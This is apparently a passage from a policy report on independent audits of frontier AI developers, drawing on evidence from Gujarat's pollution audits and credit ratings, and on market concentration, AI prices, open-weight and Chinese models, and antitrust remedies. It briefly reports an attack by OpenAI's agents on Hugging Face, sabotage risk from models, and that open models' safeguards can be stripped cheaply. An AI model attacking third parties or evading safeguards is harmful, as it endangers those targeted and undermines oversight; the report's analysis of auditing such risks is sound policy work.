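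Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from the first, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the fourth, where it could rule out any serious deception by the company. The best current work reaches the first level, such as the review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The second level requires more private information, such as details of training, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

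At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. They rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and developers sometimes changed it during that time. Several of the paper's co-authors work for AI assessment organizations, which would gain from demand for deeper audits.

### When honesty pays

An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its revenue if one of them leaves, while an auditor with a hundred loses 1 percent. A simple model shows how this affects an auditor that finds a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw, the client leaves with probability q. If it keeps quiet, the client stays, but the public learns of the cover-up with probability p, and then every client leaves. With n equal clients, an honest auditor expects to keep n − q of them and a dishonest one expects to keep n(1 − p). Honesty therefore pays if

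p > q/n

If an offended client always leaves, an auditor with three clients has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of dishonesty being exposed is above 33 percent, compared with 1 percent for an auditor with a hundred clients.

The international ethics code for accountants addresses this danger. If a listed company provides more than 15 percent of its auditor's fees two years in a row, the auditor must take extra precautions, and if this continues for five years, it normally has to give up the client. A firm whose only income was equal audit fees from the six signatories of the White House accord would get 17 percent from each, which is above that threshold.

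Auditors may also need a developer's help to do their work. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The credits were not a fee, and the investigation would have been much more expensive without them. But an auditor that relies on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason not to offend it, even if someone else pays for the audit.

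### What a small industry makes easier

Skilled auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside assessment of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. If 300 people were available and divided evenly, three developers would get 100 each, but thirty would get only ten each.

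With so few companies to watch, a regulator could also station inspectors permanently in their offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every nuclear plant and moves them after seven years at most to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Permanent inspectors can still miss major problems. About 65 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that its regulator had not followed up on warnings.

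One team of auditors could compare all the developers and notice, for example, that one of them skips a check its rivals perform. Publishing the comparison would be harder, because if a report gives the average for two companies, each can work out the other's figure.

Audits also become more valuable when customers have few alternatives. In a numerical example from Burnat and Davidson, the chance of harm is 37 percent if customers find it very hard to switch suppliers and nobody audits the supplier independently. Making it easier to switch lowers the chance to 27 percent. Adding strong audit rights as well lowers it to zero, and under the model's formulas those rights would be enough even if switching stayed hard. However, the model assumes that the auditor is independent.

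### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. The state already required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could take away their certificates for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

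Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
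- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

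A Gujarat audit team could have up to 15 plants as clients, so losing one would not have ruined it. But hardly anyone checked the reports, so inaccurate ones were unlikely to be exposed, and a reputation for leniency attracted business. The experiment raised the chance of exposure by repeating measurements, and it nearly eliminated the commercial reward for leniency by no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Neither change requires a large number of companies to audit.

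Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. The regulator still found the results convincing enough to begin changing its rules, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programs. The four changes would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney a week later, or repeat a test on a model, but it cannot easily repeat a judgment about a company's safety culture.

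### Would more auditors help?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011) could compare industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

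The two older agencies' ratings became higher and less accurate where Fitch gained more business. In one comparison, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with high ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not become harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the older agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Keeley made a similar argument about banks.

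Later studies disagree about the effect. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link between it and inflated ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. A study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained business but fell after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained business.

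Duflo and colleagues also cite direct evidence that dependence on a client matters. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

Brundage and colleagues use Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. A large auditor can therefore have the same problem as a small one if its partners' careers depend on keeping one client happy.

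In *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (2010), Shuping Chen, Sunny Sun and Donghui Wu found that between 1995 and 2000, individual auditors were less likely to criticize the accounts of their most important clients than those of other clients. The pattern reversed from 2001 to 2004, after China strengthened its regulation of auditors and protection of investors. It seems that a credible threat of punishment can outweigh the fear of losing a big client.

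Research on the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) links concentration to higher quality in some cases and lower quality in others. *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) compared 42 countries. Companies' reported earnings were more reliable where the four had a larger combined market share, but less reliable where one or two dominated the others. In *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (2013), Nathan Newton, Dechun Wang and Michael Wilkins found that American companies had to correct their accounts more often in cities where auditors competed more. These are correlations, and places with more competition differ in other ways. Still, together with the rating studies, they give reason to doubt that more auditors would help if developers could shop for a lenient one.

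### The December deadline

The six signatories of the White House accord have given themselves until December 31, 2026, to hire their auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges set no date for the auditors to finish.

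The companies will write the standards themselves, and they are due to hire auditors a month before those standards must be in place. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

Developers can choose from several kinds of auditor. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and four other organizations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards. Conventional security firms already check some developers' computer systems. Governments also test models; Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

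States have also begun to regulate the auditors. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for what the auditor can see and what the developer must publish, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. California will designate independent verification organizations under SB 813, but Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A second California law creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. A software trade group opposed them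 because California would have its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators so the state can verify what companies tell it. The careers of people who worked on the report show how small the pool of experts is. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, which would protect independence but make experts harder to hire.

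### Who should choose and pay?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely more on a federal regulator, and the SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic published its own plan in June 2026, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces part of it. Under this plan, a developer would engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer, show the evaluator its unredacted risk report and let the evaluator publish a critical review.

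| Design | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the results? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Gujarat's old system: 29% false reports |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | The public, in part | Gujarat's old system, but with more publicity |
| Anthropic's plan | Developer | Not specified | The public, except for secrets | Gujarat's old system, but with more publicity |
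| SAFE AI draft | Government | Probably government | Government | Bank and nuclear inspectors: mixed |
| Insurer hires the auditor | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Cyber insurance: little checking |
| Random assignment, paid by a levy | Regulator | All developers | Regulator | Gujarat experiment: about 80% fewer false reports |

Assigning auditors at random is the best-supported way to keep them independent, though the evidence comes from one experiment in one Indian state. Publishing results would probably also help, because other experts could then spot a weak audit. Anthropic's plan is good on publication, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

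A levy based on revenue would also suit newcomers. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, while a start-up with $10 million in annual sales would pay $10,000. If it had to buy its own audit for $5 million, it would spend half its revenue. Developers might object to an assigned auditor that also works for their rivals, so the regulator would have to enforce strict confidentiality.

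### Would the auditors become concentrated too?

Auditing frontier AI has high fixed costs, since a firm needs specialists, secure offices and computing power before it takes on a client. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year for audits, and an auditor has to spend $15 million a year to stay qualified. The $60 million market can support at most four auditors. With only three developers, it could support at most two. Registration and certification would add to the fixed cost, though small specialists could share it by auditing as a group, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

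Having few auditors could make each one more independent. Each would have more clients, and a developer that must have an audit can't credibly threaten to leave if it has no other auditor to hire. But a mistake in one auditor's methods could affect half the industry.

Large auditors can also be hard to punish, as large banks were. By 2006 the Big Four audited 98 percent of American public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). A fifth large firm, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed after the Enron scandal. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors accepted $456 million and agreed not to pursue a conviction if the firm complied with their terms. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared that a conviction would leave only three large firms.

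An AI auditor in the same position would have less to fear from exposure, and so less reason to report an important client's flaws. If government testers such as Britain's institute kept enough staff to take over an audit at short notice, a regulator could ban a dishonest auditor without leaving its clients unaudited.

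## What would concentration do to prices, choice and open models?

If licensing and liability rules kept newcomers out of the market, the many companies that build products on someone else's model would have fewer suppliers to bargain with.

### What buyers lose and developers save

We can estimate the loss with the entry model from the start of this report. Its large market is worth $100 billion, and each developer in it has a fixed cost of $1 billion a year. The table shows yearly totals in billions of dollars.

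| Developers | Buyers' benefit | Developers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 42.4 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 36.5 |

Going from nine developers to four saves $5 billion a year in duplicated research and training, and leaves buyers and developers together $3.5 billion better off. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that free entry can bring in too many firms, because a newcomer takes much of its business from rivals. This is the best economic argument for having fewer developers. But buyers lose $8.5 billion, while developers gain $12 billion.

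The model also assumes that all nine developers build the same thing. If they try different ideas, some of the spending it counts as duplicated pays for experiments. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a much better training method. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five developers and 19 percent with two. A large developer can pursue several ideas at once, but the same few managers decide which ones to drop.

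### Developers that compete with their customers

Several frontier developers also sell applications, which gives them a reason to treat rival application makers badly. Suppose a developer charges a coding start-up $12 a month for a typical customer's use of its model, and the start-up has $4 of other costs, so it must charge $16 to break even. If the developer sells its own coding tool for $15, the start-up can't match that price without losing money. If a second developer offers a comparable model for $9, the start-up can charge $13 and compete.

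Economists call this vertical foreclosure, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how it could work in AI. A developer can also refuse to sell. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic had its own coding tool, though its co-founder Jared Kaplan said the reason was the expected sale to OpenAI. Windsurf could still offer its customers Google's Gemini.

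Common ownership of a model and an application can also help customers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merger between a developer and a company that deploys its model removes the license fee between them, which gives the merged company more reason to work on adapting the model. The drawback is that the merged company no longer switches to a newcomer's model that might be easier to adapt. If newcomers are already unable to enter the market, such a merger will look harmless because there is no newcomer's model to switch to.

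### Can competition among applications make up for it?

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer that supplies two competing application makers. Its example is OpenAI, whose models Harvey and Thomson Reuters have both fine-tuned, or trained further on their own specialized data, to make legal assistants.

The developer first sets a fee for fine-tuning and a fee per query. Each application maker then decides how much data, V, to use, and each unit of data adds one unit to the product's quality, q. Finally, each sets its price, p. Demand for firm i's product, when its rival is firm j, is

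dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − q_j)

The two θ terms measure how readily customers switch for a lower price or for better quality. Fine-tuning costs the developer c_F × V² in computing, and preparing the data costs the application maker c_V × V².

A rule that makes prices easier to compare increases price competition (θₚ). Application makers cut their prices, which means they earn less from each customer that better quality would attract, so they have less reason to fine-tune. The developer responds by lowering its fine-tuning fee, which restores some of that incentive. Qian and colleagues find that consumers gain from more price competition only if the cost of fine-tuning, measured by c_F + 2c_V, is above a certain level. Below that level, the lost quality outweighs the lower price.

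Solving the economic model for one set of values shows both outcomes. In this example, the AI model has zero quality before fine-tuning, θ_q is 0.5, c_V is 0.3, and θₚ doubles from 1 to 2.

| | Cheap computing (c_F = 0.35) | Expensive computing (c_F = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Quality added by fine-tuning | 0.64 → 0.53 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
| Consumers' benefit | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.16 → 0.19 |

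More competition over quality, by contrast, always helps consumers in this model. It also raises the developer's profits and lowers those of the application makers, who would probably resist it. A government could encourage this competition by punishing companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do.

Qian and colleagues assume a single developer, so they can't say how much a second one would help. They do show that strong competition among applications is an unreliable substitute for competition among developers, especially as computing gets cheaper.

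### What has happened to prices

Prices have fallen quickly even though a few companies dominate frontier AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

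Other measures show a slower decline. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the lowest list price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that list prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for capability, fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent), but did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu found no clear decline in the price of a completed task. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model has therefore saved far more than one who doesn't switch. Zhu's data leave out private discounts, which may have grown.

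Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Nearly all of the decline Zhu measured came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and half of it occurred in February and September 2025. An approval rule that delays new models would therefore delay price declines. But OpenAI released several of the models responsible, so an incumbent can also bring prices down.

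The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until others catch up. With fewer competitors, that premium would probably last longer. Investors, who have covered heavy losses at OpenAI and elsewhere, may also account for some of the decline in cost.

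### How close are open-weight models?

The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off a customer who has already downloaded it, and hosting companies compete to run the same model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before each open-weight model's release a closed model had first reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Year | Days behind at release |
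|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 2026 | 175 |

The gap between open and closed models has not steadily grown or shrunk, and it would be larger if it included models that developers keep private. But open models can now do more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

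*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that the threat to frontier developers is smaller than it looks, because they keep making a given level of capability cheaper themselves. Open models are also harder to deploy. In a survey that Mozilla reports, they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed models, a gap Mozilla attributes more to the tools around them than to their capability.

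Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Both companies were already established, so their releases give buyers more choice but don't show that a newcomer can still enter the market.

### American companies and Chinese models

According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace that routes requests to many developers' models. It handles only part of the market, but large American companies have also adopted Chinese models.

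On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of three of these companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the underlying model.

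The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that state funds help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses and that new licenses already require some large users to negotiate separate terms. It compares the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. DeepSeek raised its price for model output by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it, so tougher terms would mainly affect its access to later versions. DoorDash said it would need six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

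The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and starting an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Under the proposed bans, companies like Airbnb could still use Chinese models in their ordinary business.

Buyers covered by the bars would have a weaker alternative to closed American models. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models, while Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. American developers could charge these buyers more unless the proposed initiative closed that gap.

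### When foreign supply helps and when it defeats the rule

Suppose a company can run a Chinese open-weight model for $2 a task, and a better American model would save it $1 of staff time on each task. American developers can't charge the company more than $3 a task, whether there are five of them or one. Foreign models therefore prevent much of the harm from concentration when a model a few months behind can do the work and the buyer can switch easily. They don't limit what developers can charge for work that only the newest models can do.

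If buyers can switch to models that a rule doesn't cover, the effect on the rule depends on its purpose. If American developers had to license their training data and Chinese developers did not, buyers could avoid the extra cost by using Chinese models. Copyright owners would lose income and some training might move abroad, but nobody would be less safe as a direct result.

A safety rule is different, because the foreign model may soon have the same dangerous ability. Epoch AI estimated in October that the delay was six to seven months for cybersecurity, but the chairs think it is already shorter. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos had five months earlier. They add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

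Holding back an American model therefore gives defenders perhaps five to seven months to fix the flaws it can find, which is valuable if they use the time. But if the rule makes American models so expensive or slow to arrive that ordinary businesses switch to untested foreign ones, it could leave those businesses less safe. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the same tests to any company that offers a model commercially in the United States, including one that hosts a Chinese model, though this wouldn't stop criminals who run such a model themselves.

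### Antitrust enforcement

Antitrust law can stop a developer from buying its rivals or signing exclusive deals with distributors, and it can do so without adding to a newcomer's costs. In September 2025 the judge in the US government's search case against Google barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Competition authorities can also act quickly. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that would have excluded rival chatbots, about two months after Meta announced them.

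That speed is unusual. The Google case took nearly five years to reach a remedy, and a model can lose its lead in three months. American law also does little to protect the coding start-up in the earlier example. The Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals need not leave them a profitable margin. And if a licensing statute keeps newcomers out, the incumbents may have done nothing illegal. Antitrust enforcement is therefore better at stopping incumbents from making concentration worse than at undoing concentration caused by a safety law.

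### Access duties

Lawmakers could instead require a dominant developer to serve all customers on equal terms, as telephone companies must. *The Inference Bottleneck* builds on one such proposal, called Neutral Inference. It looks at how much customers rely on a developer, whether the developer gains from favoring its own products, and whether it can discriminate. The best argument for this duty is that it protects application makers even if only two or three developers remain. The compulsory license for piano rolls protected manufacturers in a similar way.

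But a song is the same for every manufacturer, while an AI developer can give a rival slower answers or later access to a new model, and such discrimination is hard to prove. Someone would also have to set an affordable price, as with a compulsory license. To operate safely, a developer must be able to refuse dangerous customers, but it could use safety as an excuse to refuse competitors. The evidence so far comes from older industries and economic models, so a narrow rule against developers favoring their own applications would be a more cautious start than full price control.

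### Public computing

Public computing is the only one of these remedies that directly adds new developers. A Swiss public consortium trained the Apertus model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the final training run would have cost about $9 million. Apertus shows that a government can pay for a useful, independent model, but Apertus is not near the frontier.

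Several Chinese cities subsidize computing. Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30 percent of a company's computing costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million and covers up to half, according to Qian and colleagues. In their model, subsidies for fine-tuning always raise the developer's profits, but they benefit consumers by more than they cost the government only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap and the subsidy isn't too large. A subsidy that goes through a dominant developer could therefore strengthen it, so a government that wants more competition should give computing time directly to newcomers.

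Producing a frontier developer would take much larger sums. Shenzhen's yearly budget is about $70 million, or 0.4 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. The same money could pay for several models the size of Apertus, or for many specialized ones.
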